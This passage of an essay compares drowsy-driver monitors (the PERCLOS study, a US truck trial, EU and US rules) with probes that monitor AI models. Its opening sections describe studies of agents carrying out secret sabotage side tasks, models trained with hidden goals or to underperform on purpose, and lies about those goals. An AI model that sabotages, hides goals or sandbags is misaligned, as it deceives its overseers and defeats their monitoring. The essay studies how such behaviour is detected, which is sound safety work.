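Sleep researchers had no precise definition of drowsiness either, but in the PERCLOS study they could reliably produce it by keeping people awake and measure its effect by counting late button presses. AI researchers can get a model to make false statements through instructions, stories or training, but in each case the statements can be explained without strategic deception. Nobody has found a way to reliably make a model more strategically deceptive, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure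 the effect if someone did. No detector of strategic deception has therefore met the standard set by the PERCLOS study.

Developers can come closer to that standard if they monitor for harmful actions instead of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. A second model labelled each step by the task it served, and anyone could check those labels against the record of the agent's actions.

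After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They then compared the probe's scores for an inserted "No" and an inserted "Yes". On one set of tasks, the probe's best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. For the largest Qwen model in the study, at a 1% false alarm rate, the percentage of sabotage steps flagged by the best probe was 25 to 28 points higher than for a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model.

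This is good evidence that a probe can detect sabotage someone ordered. It is weaker evidence about an agent that acts on its own plan, whose activations might look different. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data. On a second set of much longer tasks, a general question led to false alarms, so they asked specifically about a "hidden side task", which a real operator might not know to ask about.

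### Running the same model again

AI researchers have one advantage over sleep researchers, which is that they can restart a model from exactly the same state thousands of times, with one word of the prompt changed. Sleep researchers can't return a tired volunteer to exactly the state he was in during an earlier test.

Smith and colleagues recommend using this to separate reflex from strategy. With the loan model, for example, researchers could say in the prompt that nobody checks the summaries. If the model then mentioned nationality, that would suggest it had been hiding that factor from the monitor. If the harsh wording stayed the same, habit would be the better explanation.

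*Thought Branches* (2025) applies reruns to the chain of thought. The researchers remove one sentence, have the model continue many times from the text before it, and compare the outcomes with those of runs that kept the sentence. If the model takes a certain action in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence has a large effect on that action. A removed idea often comes back in a later sentence, so the researchers also look at runs where it never reappears. These tests can show whether a written plan to mislead influences the model's action, but they can't detect a plan that the model never writes.

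Hollinsworth and colleagues used repeated runs to establish what a model believed. They asked each model multiple-choice questions and kept only those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and reran each question up to 16 times, to collect both answers that followed the hint and answers that did not. The best probes separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, except on some of the smallest models.

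A model that sees an answer key may come to treat the key as correct, in which case its new answer isn't a lie. The researchers partly avoided this problem by also asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. If it gave a different answer all ten times it was asked without the key, "yes" is false even if the model now treats the key as correct. But on most of the models, the probability the model assigned to an honest reply detected these lies about as accurately as the best probes did, so the lies were probably not well hidden.

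They also tested whether probes could tell a model's false denials of a hidden goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. On five of eight model organisms, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. One of the five had learned to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional cloud company. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users.

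The probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.63, was on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had this goal, since the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right. Tijerina and colleagues likewise suspected their ground truth, an eyelid measure, when their lane monitor disagreed with it. Questioning the ground truth in such cases makes it hard for any result to count against the monitor.

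The lesson of the PERCLOS study partly applies to known falsehoods. Reruns give researchers evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe, but researchers have to assume that those beliefs stay the same when the prompt changes. Reruns also don't protect against a model that suspects it is being tested, because it may suspect this on every run.

### Claims that anyone can check

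A false factual claim is much easier to label than deception, because the evidence lies outside the model. Language models sometimes invent names, dates and citations, which researchers call hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag these inventions as the model writes them. To get the labels, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, search the web for every name, date and reference in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support.

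The labels were far from perfect, but the researchers could measure how imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81% of these and wrongly flagged 16% of the details that they had left alone. Errors of that size matter. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 details, of which 200 are false, and the labels go wrong at the same rates:

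- Labelled false: 161 of the 200 false details and 126 of the 800 true ones, 287 in all
- Apparent detection rate of a flawless probe: 161 ÷ 287 = 56%

The probe would appear to miss almost half of the false details even though it was right every time. Someone who knows the labels' error rates can correct for this, but nobody knows those rates for strategic deception.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. A stronger version of the probe, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90 and caught 72% of the invented details at a 10% false alarm rate. These probes worked almost as well on text written by a different model, so they seem to detect mostly whether a claim looks false, rather than a state peculiar to a model that is making something up. That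 is fine for a monitor of false claims, but it would not show that the model knew it was inventing them.

Good labels don't guarantee that a probe will work on new material either. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that the activation pattern that separates hallucinated from accurate text in one dataset has almost nothing in common with the pattern in another. When *PARALLAX* (2026) compared published detectors that read a model's internal state, five scored close to chance on every dataset. Only two independent methods consistently did better than chance on the two main datasets. The researchers found these failures because they had labels they could check.

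Of these targets, AI developers can follow the sleep researchers' example most closely with false factual claims. They can check a probe's results against outside evidence, estimate how often that evidence is wrong, and repeat the test on new kinds of text. But being able to test a probe this way doesn't make it good enough to use. Obeso and colleagues also tried a system that stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations substantially meant losing about half of the model's correct answers.

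## False alarms in the American truck trial

PERCLOS tracked lapses of attention well when trained people scored it from video in a laboratory. The US federal road safety agency sponsored a trial to find out whether a camera could measure PERCLOS in a moving truck, and whether drivers would respond usefully to its alerts. Virginia Tech's transportation institute collected the data on working trucks between 2002 and 2005. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) contains the main analysis.

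The trial covered 102 drivers, all but one of them men, from three trucking companies. They drove 46 trucks for 2.4 million miles while cameras filmed their faces and the road. Devices on their wrists recorded movement, which the researchers used to estimate sleep. At first the drowsiness monitor ran silently in every truck and only recorded the alerts it would have given. After an average of 39 days, it began to sound for the 78 drivers in the test group but stayed silent for the 24 in the control group. The researchers could therefore compare the test group both with the control group and with its own earlier driving.

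*The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test* (Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues, 2008) describes the assignment to groups as random, but the later analysis calls the design "quasi-experimental". Breakdowns and delivery schedules changed how long each driver spent in each phase, and missing data left 96 drivers in the main analysis.

### How the device raised an alert

The monitor was a dashboard box with an infrared camera. On the medium setting, the default once the alerts were on, it calculated PERCLOS over the previous three minutes. It sounded a single tone at 9%, or about 16 seconds of closure. At 12%, or about 22 seconds, it repeated a warning every second until the driver pressed a button. Drivers could change the volume and the sound. They could also choose a low setting, with the first tone at 10% over five minutes, or a high setting, with the first tone at 8% over one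 minute.

These thresholds were far above the 1.2% that Wierwille's group had used. A monitor with such a high threshold should raise few false alarms if it measures the eyelids correctly, but this one often did not, because it counted the eyes as closed whenever it could not detect them. Looking at a mirror or down at a logbook therefore raised the score. Nine two-second looks at the mirrors within three minutes add up to 18 seconds, enough to set off the first tone for a wide-awake driver preparing to change lanes. A knock that moved the camera could have the same effect.

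The device was meant to go into standby at low speeds and when the cab was bright, because the camera worked badly in daylight. But its light sensor sometimes gave false readings, and tunnels and storms could activate the device during the day. One driver let the alarm sound throughout a spell of heavy rain, apparently to keep his attention on the road, and silenced it as soon as he was out of the rain.

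The researchers avoided some likely causes of failure by recruiting people who did not wear glasses at the wheel and whose eyes reflected the infrared light well. Even so, 29 of the 41 units had at least one hardware or software fault during the trial. The most common fault was a speaker coming loose inside the box.

### One valid alert in twenty

To find out how many alerts were valid, Blanco and colleagues had reviewers watch the video from before each one. They considered only alerts from the conditions that suited the device best, when the cab was dark and the truck had been travelling at 35 miles an hour or more for at least half an hour. There were 74,638 such alerts. The reviewers checked 15,386 of them and found that slow eyelid closure had caused 721 (4.69%), which is about one valid alert for every 20 false ones.

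The share of valid alerts varied greatly between drivers. It was 41.7% for one driver, but the median was 1.3%, and 31 of the 90 drivers with any alerts had no valid ones in the sample. A driver's experience of the device could therefore be much worse than the overall figure suggests.

The reviewers' errors have little effect on the share of alerts judged valid. A more experienced reviewer agreed with only 52% of their early "valid" verdicts, so the researchers had every such verdict checked again. The same reviewer agreed with 98% of the "invalid" verdicts. If the other 2% were mistakes and that rate held for the whole sample, the reviewers missed roughly 280 valid alerts. Adding them would raise the valid share to about 6.5%.

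The 4.69% is a generous estimate of the monitor's precision, because "valid" meant only that the driver's eyelids had closed slowly. Nobody independently checked whether the driver was drowsy. The researchers also did not review periods without alerts, so nobody can calculate the device's detection rate or false alarm rate from this sample.

The camera also measured eyelid closure badly. For 294 random moments within the favourable conditions, the researchers compared its PERCLOS scores with scores that people had worked out frame by frame from video. The correlation was 0.09, which is close to no relationship. The laboratory experiment had validated PERCLOS as people score it, and the truck device's scores barely tracked that measure.

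### What changed when the alerts came on

According to the trial's summary, drivers in the test group were less drowsy. That claim is based on the camera's own PERCLOS scores, which were significantly lower after the alerts came on than before, by 1.44 percentage points. The difference between the test and control groups in the same phase was about as large but not statistically significant.

Looking away from the road also raised this score, so a drop in it may not mean that drivers were less drowsy. Drivers who heard an alert whenever they checked their mirrors may have checked them less, or sat so that the camera could see their eyes. Blanco and colleagues raise this possibility and note that less mirror-checking could be dangerous, but they did not study where drivers looked. The scores that people worked out from video did not change significantly, but they came from random moments that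 included daytime driving, when the device was silent, so they might have diluted a real effect at night. On balance, the evidence that the alerts reduced drowsiness is weak.

Valid alerts did not become rarer once the device began sounding, although the researchers had expected them to as drivers learned to rest. In that phase, the test group had slightly more valid alerts a week than the control group, and no significant change from its own silent phase. One explanation in the analysis is that some drivers kept going for longer because they trusted the device to warn them when to stop. Another possible explanation is that the device was switched from its low setting to medium when the alerts came on, which by itself would make alerts more frequent.

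To test whether the device improved safety, the researchers counted 1,124 safety-critical events: 28 crashes, 112 near-crashes and 984 milder conflicts that called for braking or steering to avoid a crash. They found no significant overall difference between the groups. In the test group, the rate rose from 2.43 events per 100 hours of driving before the alerts were turned on to 2.74 afterwards. In the control group, it fell from 4.29 to 3.15 over the corresponding periods. The difference between these trends was borderline significant and unfavorable to the device, but it did not appear in the hours when the device could have sounded.

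Those hours contained only 221 events, including five crashes. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but it does rule out an obvious benefit from the prototype.

The alerts also did not lead drivers to sleep more. The test group averaged 5.5 hours of sleep a day before the alerts began and 5.7 hours afterwards, but the control group's average rose by about as much. Only one of four measures of sleep quality improved significantly, the longest unbroken stretch of sleep, which grew by about ten minutes. With several measures tested, one such result could easily be chance.

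### What drivers did after an alert

The device was supposed to persuade drowsy drivers to stop and rest. In surveys, they reported that they often talked on the phone or rolled down a window instead. (When a warning should come, and what it should tell the driver to do, is the subject of later experiments.)

The video supports the drivers' account. Reviewers watched the five minutes after each of the 721 valid alerts, including those the device recorded silently. Most often the driver looked away from the road ahead, shifted in the seat or touched his face. Drivers who heard the alert did these things about as often as drivers who did not. They also did not stop sooner. In the test group, the average time from a valid alert to a break of at least ten minutes was 59 minutes when the alert was silent and 66 minutes when it sounded.

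A truck driver may have a delivery to make and no safe place to park, so it would be unfair to call the drivers stubborn. Blanco and colleagues warn that alerts drivers cannot act on are likely to frustrate them. The device also displayed the longest eye closure and the number of alerts so far, but gave no instructions.

Some drivers found ways to override the alarm without resting. Reviewers saw them turn it down to its lowest volume and sometimes turn up the radio. Four drivers let the alarm sound continuously so they would not have to keep pressing the button. Doing so also prevented the device from going into standby properly. The researchers excluded these four from their analysis of how people used the controls, so it understates how often drivers let the alarm sound.

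### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

The usual explanation for behaviour like this is alert fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect. People who hear many false alarms learn that alarms are seldom valid, and begin to respond late or not at all. Ignoring a poor alarm can be a reasonable decision, although the word "fatigue" suggests weariness. If a truck driver took a 20-minute break after every alert, and one alert in 21 was valid, he would spend seven hours parked for each valid alert.

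An alarm influences people when it is silent as well as when it sounds. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting while it is silent. A driver complies by pulling over after an alert, and relies on the device by carrying on at four in the morning because it has been quiet.

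In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often the monitor is right when it stays silent. On this theory, false alarms make people slow to respond to the next alarm, whereas misses make them keep checking for themselves. Whoever sets a monitor's threshold then has to trade one effect against the other.

To separate the two effects, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone while searching the ground below (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). An automated aid watched the aircraft's instruments for faults. For one group, the aid was always right. For two others, it was right only 60% of the time, erring towards false alerts in one group and towards misses in the other. A fourth group had no aid. The researchers tracked where people looked, and the results fitted the distinction between compliance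 and reliance.

But compliance and reliance are not completely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a tracking task and instruments to monitor, again with an imperfect aid. An aid that tended to miss faults reduced only the students' reliance on it. An aid that tended to raise false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt their overall performance more. A plausible reason is that a false alarm is hard to overlook, while someone busy with another task may never notice a miss. If that is right, a designer who lowers a threshold to catch more real cases may make the responder trust the monitor less both when it sounds an alarm and when it is silent.

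Evidence from real work is less clear. In 2009, Wickens and another group of colleagues published a study of 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of possible mid-air collisions. About 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond to them. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

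This is good evidence that false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect, but truck drivers may be less tolerant of them than controllers. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with about one in twenty in the trucks. Controllers could also check on their screens whether two aircraft were converging, but a driver has no similar way to check how often his eyes have been closing.

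### Does alert fatigue explain the trial?

The drivers' answers seem at first to count against the theory. The survey analysis covered 48 drivers, 33 of them from the test group. They reported that they rarely ignored the device, and most said that the false alarms had not stopped them from relying on it. Before the trial they had been optimistic that it would make their driving safer, but afterwards they were generally neutral about it and hesitated to recommend it to others.

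Drivers and researchers may have meant different things by "ignoring" an alarm. A driver who hears the alarm, presses the button and opens a window has not ignored it, although he has not done what it was meant to make him do. In the first week with sound, drivers took an average of 51 seconds to silence a full alert. By the third week they took 13 seconds, and for most of the next two months the weekly average stayed below 30. Under the theory, responses should have become slower and slower, but they were faster than at the start. The button records are ambiguous, however, because drivers may have pressed quickly only to stop the noise.

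The best support for the theory comes from the drivers with the strongest opinions, ten clearly in favour of the device and four clearly against it.

| | In favour (10 drivers) | Against (4 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 1,722 | 700 |
| Valid alerts | 104 (6.0%) | 7 (1.0%) |
| Average PERCLOS scored from video, with alerts on | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Average sleep a day, with alerts on | 5.7 hours | 4.2 hours |

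The difference in validity probably came before the difference in opinion. During the silent phase, before anyone had heard an alert, the sample included 37 valid alerts for the ten drivers and only one for the four. Something about the four drivers or their trucks seems to have made the device work badly for them, and they came to dislike it. These drivers also took longer to silence its alerts, as the theory predicts.

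However, drivers' opinions of the device were a poor guide to how soon they rested after an alert. Those who liked it drove for an average of 1 hour 47 minutes after a valid alert that they could hear before taking a break, which is a long time for drivers who supposedly trusted the device. Even for them, about 94% of alerts were false. Those who disliked it drove for an average of 1 hour 13 minutes, but that figure comes from just six alerts, so it can't show that they rested sooner.

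As the bottom half of the table shows, the four critics slept less than the ten supporters and had their eyes closed more of the time. While the alerts were on, reviewers saw signs of drowsiness before 8 of the critics' 16 safety-critical events, compared with 14 of the supporters' 141. With only four critics, this may be coincidence. If it is not, the device gave the least useful alerts to some of the drivers who most needed them.

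Drivers would probably also have been unwise to trust the device when it was quiet. During the hours when it could detect drowsiness, there were 149 safety-critical events for which the researchers considered the truck driver at fault. They saw signs of drowsiness before 48 of these. But the device had recorded an alert, heard or silent, in the hour before only 25 of the 149, so at least 23 of the 48 drowsy events came after an hour with no alert. The device's high thresholds had not kept false alarms low, and it apparently missed many real cases as well.

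Blanco and colleagues suggest that drivers may have grown used to the false alerts and stopped considering the valid ones. That is possible, but alert fatigue is a decline in response, and the trial offers no good evidence that drivers ever responded to the alerts. Averaged over the whole period with sound, they reacted to valid alerts much as they did to alerts they could not hear. They may have complied in the first days and then given up, or they may never have been willing to stop for a dashboard device. Comparing drivers' responses to their first and later valid alerts could help separate these explanations, but only roughly, because each driver received so few.

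If false alarms were the main reason drivers kept driving, a better camera should lead more of them to rest, but even a perfect camera would have changed little if the reason was the delivery schedule or the lack of parking. Truck drivers who obey an alert bear the consequences of the lost time themselves, while the staff who check alarms about an AI system might not.

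## European and American rules on how accurate a monitor must be

The truck trial used a prototype, and no law set a standard for its accuracy. Europe now requires drowsiness monitors in new vehicles, but a monitor can pass the official test while missing more than half of the drowsy drivers. American law calls for monitors that detect impaired drivers, and the federal road safety agency has told Congress that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions of errors a year. Much of the gap between these standards exists because a European monitor only has to give a warning, while an American one would have to restrict the car.

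### The European test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers cars, vans, buses and lorries with a top speed above 70 kilometres an hour. It has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The drowsiness monitor must analyse the driving, for example the steering or the vehicle's position in its lane, and manufacturers may add a camera. The monitor must work on main roads. It need not work in towns, because drivers there steer and change speed too often for current technology to detect drowsiness.

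The monitor must warn drivers whose sleepiness reaches 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It may also warn them at 7. To show this, the manufacturer tests the monitor on at least ten people, on the road or in a simulator. The participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warnings during the test so that the sound doesn't change how sleepy the participants are.

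A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The conditions for a miss are stricter. If a participant's rating rises to 8 without a warning and the drive continues, the result depends on the next rating.

| Ratings five minutes apart, no warning | How the test counts them |
|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | A miss |
| 7, 8, 7 | Not a miss, but an outlier that the manufacturer must document |
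| 7, 8, 6 | Excluded, because the ratings are probably unreliable |

The manufacturer then calculates a detection rate for each participant. The average must be above 40%, or 35% if the test is on an open road. A manufacturer can instead show statistically that the rate is above 20% for 95% of participants. The Commission prefers this second option because it is meant to ensure the monitor works for everyone.

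If ten people each become drowsy once, a monitor needs five correct warnings to pass in a simulator and four on the road. With so few people, a poor monitor can pass by luck. One that detects only 30% of drowsy episodes in the long run would pass about 15% of the time in a simulator and about 35% of the time on the road.

Outside inspectors check the manufacturer's documents and run a test that the manufacturer has designed. The monitor passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the inspectors may repeat a failed test up to twice. The Commission justified this arrangement by arguing that no machine can imitate a drowsy driver, so a standard set of tests could not fully check the monitor. It also judged the technology immature and wanted requirements that were "realistic and attainable".

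### No limit on false alarms

The regulation defines false positives, but its formula for the detection rate uses only correct warnings and misses, and neither of the two ways to pass sets a maximum for false positives. The only requirement that directly concerns them is a general one that the design must "avoid or minimise the system error rate under real driving conditions".

A device that sounded a warning every five minutes would give every participant who became drowsy a timely warning, so its detection rate would be 100%. An approval authority could still reject it, because the manufacturer must also provide evidence that the warnings respond to signs of drowsy driving. But the authority would have no numerical limit on false alarms to apply.

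Two monitors can do equally well on the European test even if one gives many more false warnings. If a driver is drowsy for 10 of 1,000 hours, a monitor with a detection rate of 40% warns correctly in 4 of those 10 hours. With a false alarm rate of 1% per hour, it also gives about 10 false warnings, so 29% of its warnings are correct. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it gives about 50 false warnings, so 7% are correct.

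The test also leaves out some of the people who could best reveal false alarms. Each participant must produce at least one correct warning or one miss, and the manufacturer can drop anyone who does not. Someone who stayed alert throughout the drive and heard three false warnings would not appear in the results.

There is a reasonable case for setting a generous limit on false warnings, or for publishing their rate without any limit, instead of setting a strict limit. People misjudge their own sleepiness, so a warning that comes while a driver reports a 6 may be early rather than false, and a strict limit could penalise the monitors that detect drowsiness first. A false warning also does little immediate harm, and manufacturers already have reason to avoid annoying customers. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review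 for the British vehicle standards agency, found no published evaluations that could be used to compare the accuracy of the systems on sale. It recommends a standard test that reports false warnings as well as detections, since drivers who lose confidence in a monitor may turn it off.

The European approach is spreading. In March 2026 the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted a drowsiness regulation based on the EU one, by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*). The new rule, UN Regulation No. 182, was expected to take effect on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026). An EU decision on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, states that the UN regulations will bind the Union. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists an October 2025 paper from Australia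 on "opportunities for improvement" in the next version.

### Muting the warnings

European rules let drivers mute the warnings but not switch off the monitor. Turning the warnings back on must take no more steps than turning them off. The warnings also come back on automatically the next time the driver starts the vehicle, although the manufacturer may first require that the driver's door has opened or that the vehicle has been off for a period of up to 15 minutes.

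Muting the warnings can also lead to the monitor switching off, because the European Commission gives muting as an example of a situation in which the monitor may deactivate itself automatically. The distinction between the two therefore protects drivers less than the return of the warnings at the next start does. A driver irritated by a bad alarm can silence it straight away, but has to make that decision again on every trip, and may be too sleepy to make it well.

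The regulation probably also leaves the decision to the driver. It requires the monitor to be a closed system that stores only the data it needs, which Deans and colleagues interpret as a ban on sharing data outside the vehicle. If they are right, a haulage company could not use the compulsory monitor to learn that one of its drivers kept triggering the alarm.

Estimates of how many drivers turn off such warnings vary widely. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, 32% of drivers said they had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring. *Choosing a new vehicle*, which reports a survey by the British road safety charity Brake, puts the figure at 7.4%. The questions may explain part of the difference, since some of Brake's respondents may not have had the feature in their cars.

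American owners of Subaru's camera system were more positive. *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, reports that nearly nine in ten kept it on most or all of the time. Only 4% said they had turned it off. Automotive Dive reports that their main reasons were annoyance and too many alerts.

Checking the cars is better than asking drivers, who may not remember or admit what they have switched off. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) describes a study of vehicles that American owners had brought in for servicing. Driver monitoring alerts were on in 90% of the vehicles, compared with 51% for lane departure warnings. This is the most reliable of the figures, but it is old and comes from a country without the European rule.

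Whether drivers leave an alarm on probably also depends on its form. In another check of American cars, IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* found that visual speeding warnings were on in 71% of vehicles that had them, and audible ones in 14%. Professional drivers may be less tolerant than car owners. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, 59% of whom said they did not use their assistance systems continuously. That figure covers several kinds of system, so it doesn't show how many drivers muted a drowsiness warning. Drivers can also leave a monitor on and trick it, as some have done with attention checks in trains and cars.

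### A monitor that can stop the car

In the United States, Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that detects impaired drivers and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The technology may measure the driver's blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or both. It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that nobody in the car has to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

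The American mandate may cover more than drunk driving, although the political argument is mostly about that. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking the public for information, NHTSA concluded that Congress had not meant to limit the mandate to alcohol. The agency therefore included drowsiness and distraction, but it concentrated on alcohol because drunk driving kills more people and because alcohol, unlike drowsiness, has a legal limit that a test can check.

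The agency also pointed out that the right response depends on the kind of impairment. An alert may help drowsy or distracted drivers pay attention again, but it can't make a drunk driver sober. A monitor that can't tell these states apart may therefore trigger the wrong response even when it correctly detects that the driver is impaired.

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA explained the delay in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress. Two reviews the agency published in 2024 had found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Breath and skin sensors are still in development, and cameras in current cars mostly look for drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness. The agency wrote that error rates near the legal alcohol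 limit remain "unacceptably high". Fix (2026) reports in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026.

Testing is another obstacle, because an American safety standard has to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a vehicle will pass. The agency therefore could not simply rely on ten volunteers and a file of documents, as Europe does. For alcohol sensors, it has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. Monitors that infer drunkenness from a driver's eyes or steering would need different tools, which the agency has not developed yet.

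Refusing to start is probably an effective response to a drunk driver, but once the car is moving, stopping it in a traffic lane could cause a crash. This is a particular problem for drowsiness, because many drivers are alert when they set off and become sleepy later.

### One error in a thousand trips

The February report contains the figures needed to see why accuracy is such a problem. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million of them involve a driver impaired by alcohol. That is about one trip in 1,800. (The estimates come from different years, and treating each episode of impaired driving as one trip is a simplification.)

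Suppose a monitor makes one decision per trip, with a detection rate of 99.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired trips | 126.9 million | 0.1 million | 127 million |
| Other trips | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion | 226.9 billion |

precision = 126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) = 36%

The monitor would miss only about 127,000 impaired trips but raise about 227 million false alarms. Almost two out of three drivers it stopped would be sober.

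NHTSA gives a lower figure. It estimates that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false alarms and misses, but does not state how it reached that range. The gap may be partly due to the word "accuracy". A monitor that never stopped anyone would be right on 99.94% of trips, so 99.9% accuracy means little without separate rates for false alarms and misses. A false alarm rate of about 0.001% to 0.01% would produce 2 million to 23 million false alarms, but that is 10 to 100 times lower than the rate in the table. The agency knows of no technology that claims to come close to even 99.9% accuracy.

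### What a false alarm costs

For someone who makes three trips a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% works out at about one false alarm a year. If the alarm is a chime, most people would hardly notice. If the car refuses to start, that one error could mean a missed shift, or a parent stranded at night with a sick child. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases. Whether to act on its alarms depends on a comparison:

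correct alarms × benefit of each > false alarms × harm of each

A warning causes little harm, and its benefit may be small too, since the drivers in the truck trial heard valid alerts and kept driving. Both are much larger for a monitor that blocks the car. A rough calculation with the agency's figures suggests that the harm and benefit of blocking are more evenly balanced than a precision of 36% makes them seem.

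NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, and estimates the cost to society at about $165 billion. That is about $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips. If a monitor stopped 99.9% of those trips and prevented the same share of the deaths, the benefit would outweigh the harm as long as the average false alarm cost less than the amount in the last column.

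| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Precision | Break-even cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 billion | 5% | $73 |
| 0.1% | 227 million | 36% | $730 |
| 0.01% | 23 million | 85% | $7,300 |
| 0.001% | 2.3 million | 98% | $73,000 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, blocking the car could be worthwhile on average even though most of the drivers stopped would be sober. At 1% it would be much harder to justify. The calculation leaves out non-fatal injuries, which would strengthen the case for blocking. It also leaves out the price of the equipment and the chance that drunk drivers would find another car, which would weaken it.

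An average also hides differences between drivers. As in the truck trial, some drivers may get many more false alarms than others. If a monitor often mistook a sober driver's eyes or driving for signs of drink, it could strand that person repeatedly, even if the national average were low.

### Whether to require an imperfect monitor

The case for requiring a monitor soon rests on the number of deaths. Representative Debbie Dingell, who pushed for the American mandate after a drunk driver killed a family from Michigan, argues that abandoning it would lead to more deaths. Congress left the choice of technology open so that manufacturers could find the best approach. Burke's *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech* reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking funding for the rule. But in June a House committee approved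 a spending bill that would block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026).

Representative Thomas Massie, who proposed the January amendment, predicts many false positives, such as a driver who swerves in a snowstorm and ends up stranded at the roadside. He also asks how drivers could appeal once their own car had flagged them as unfit. The question about appeals is serious because European drivers can ignore a warning, but a drunk driver who could dismiss the American alarm as easily probably would. An appeal would therefore need a second source of evidence, such as a breath test in the car. Neither the statute's definition of the technology nor NHTSA's February report provides for one.

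Massie and Representative Scott Perry, another opponent, point out that 31 states already use ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA agrees that these are effective for people previously convicted of drunk driving. *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, reports how many attempts the devices have blocked.

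Interlocks avoid some of the problems of a universal monitor. They measure alcohol directly from a deliberate breath, and they are given to people who are more likely than average to drive drunk, so the base rate is higher and more of the alarms should be correct. The inconvenience is also easier to justify for a convicted driver. But interlocks do nothing about drunk drivers the police have never caught.

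The argument over European warnings is different because a mistake does much less harm. Supporters can say that catching 40% of drowsy drivers is better than catching none, and that a modest requirement gives manufacturers a reason to fit the technology and improve it. That would be persuasive if drivers treated the monitor only as an extra safeguard, but some may take the absence of a warning to mean that they are fit to drive, even though a monitor that barely passes the test may miss six drowsy episodes in ten. If the monitor also gives many false alarms, drivers may mute it and lose the correct warnings too.

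A low required detection rate seems defensible for a warning, but the lack of any published false alarm rate does not. If manufacturers have to report only one of a warning system's two error rates, regulators can't tell whether the system is becoming accurate enough for a stronger response.

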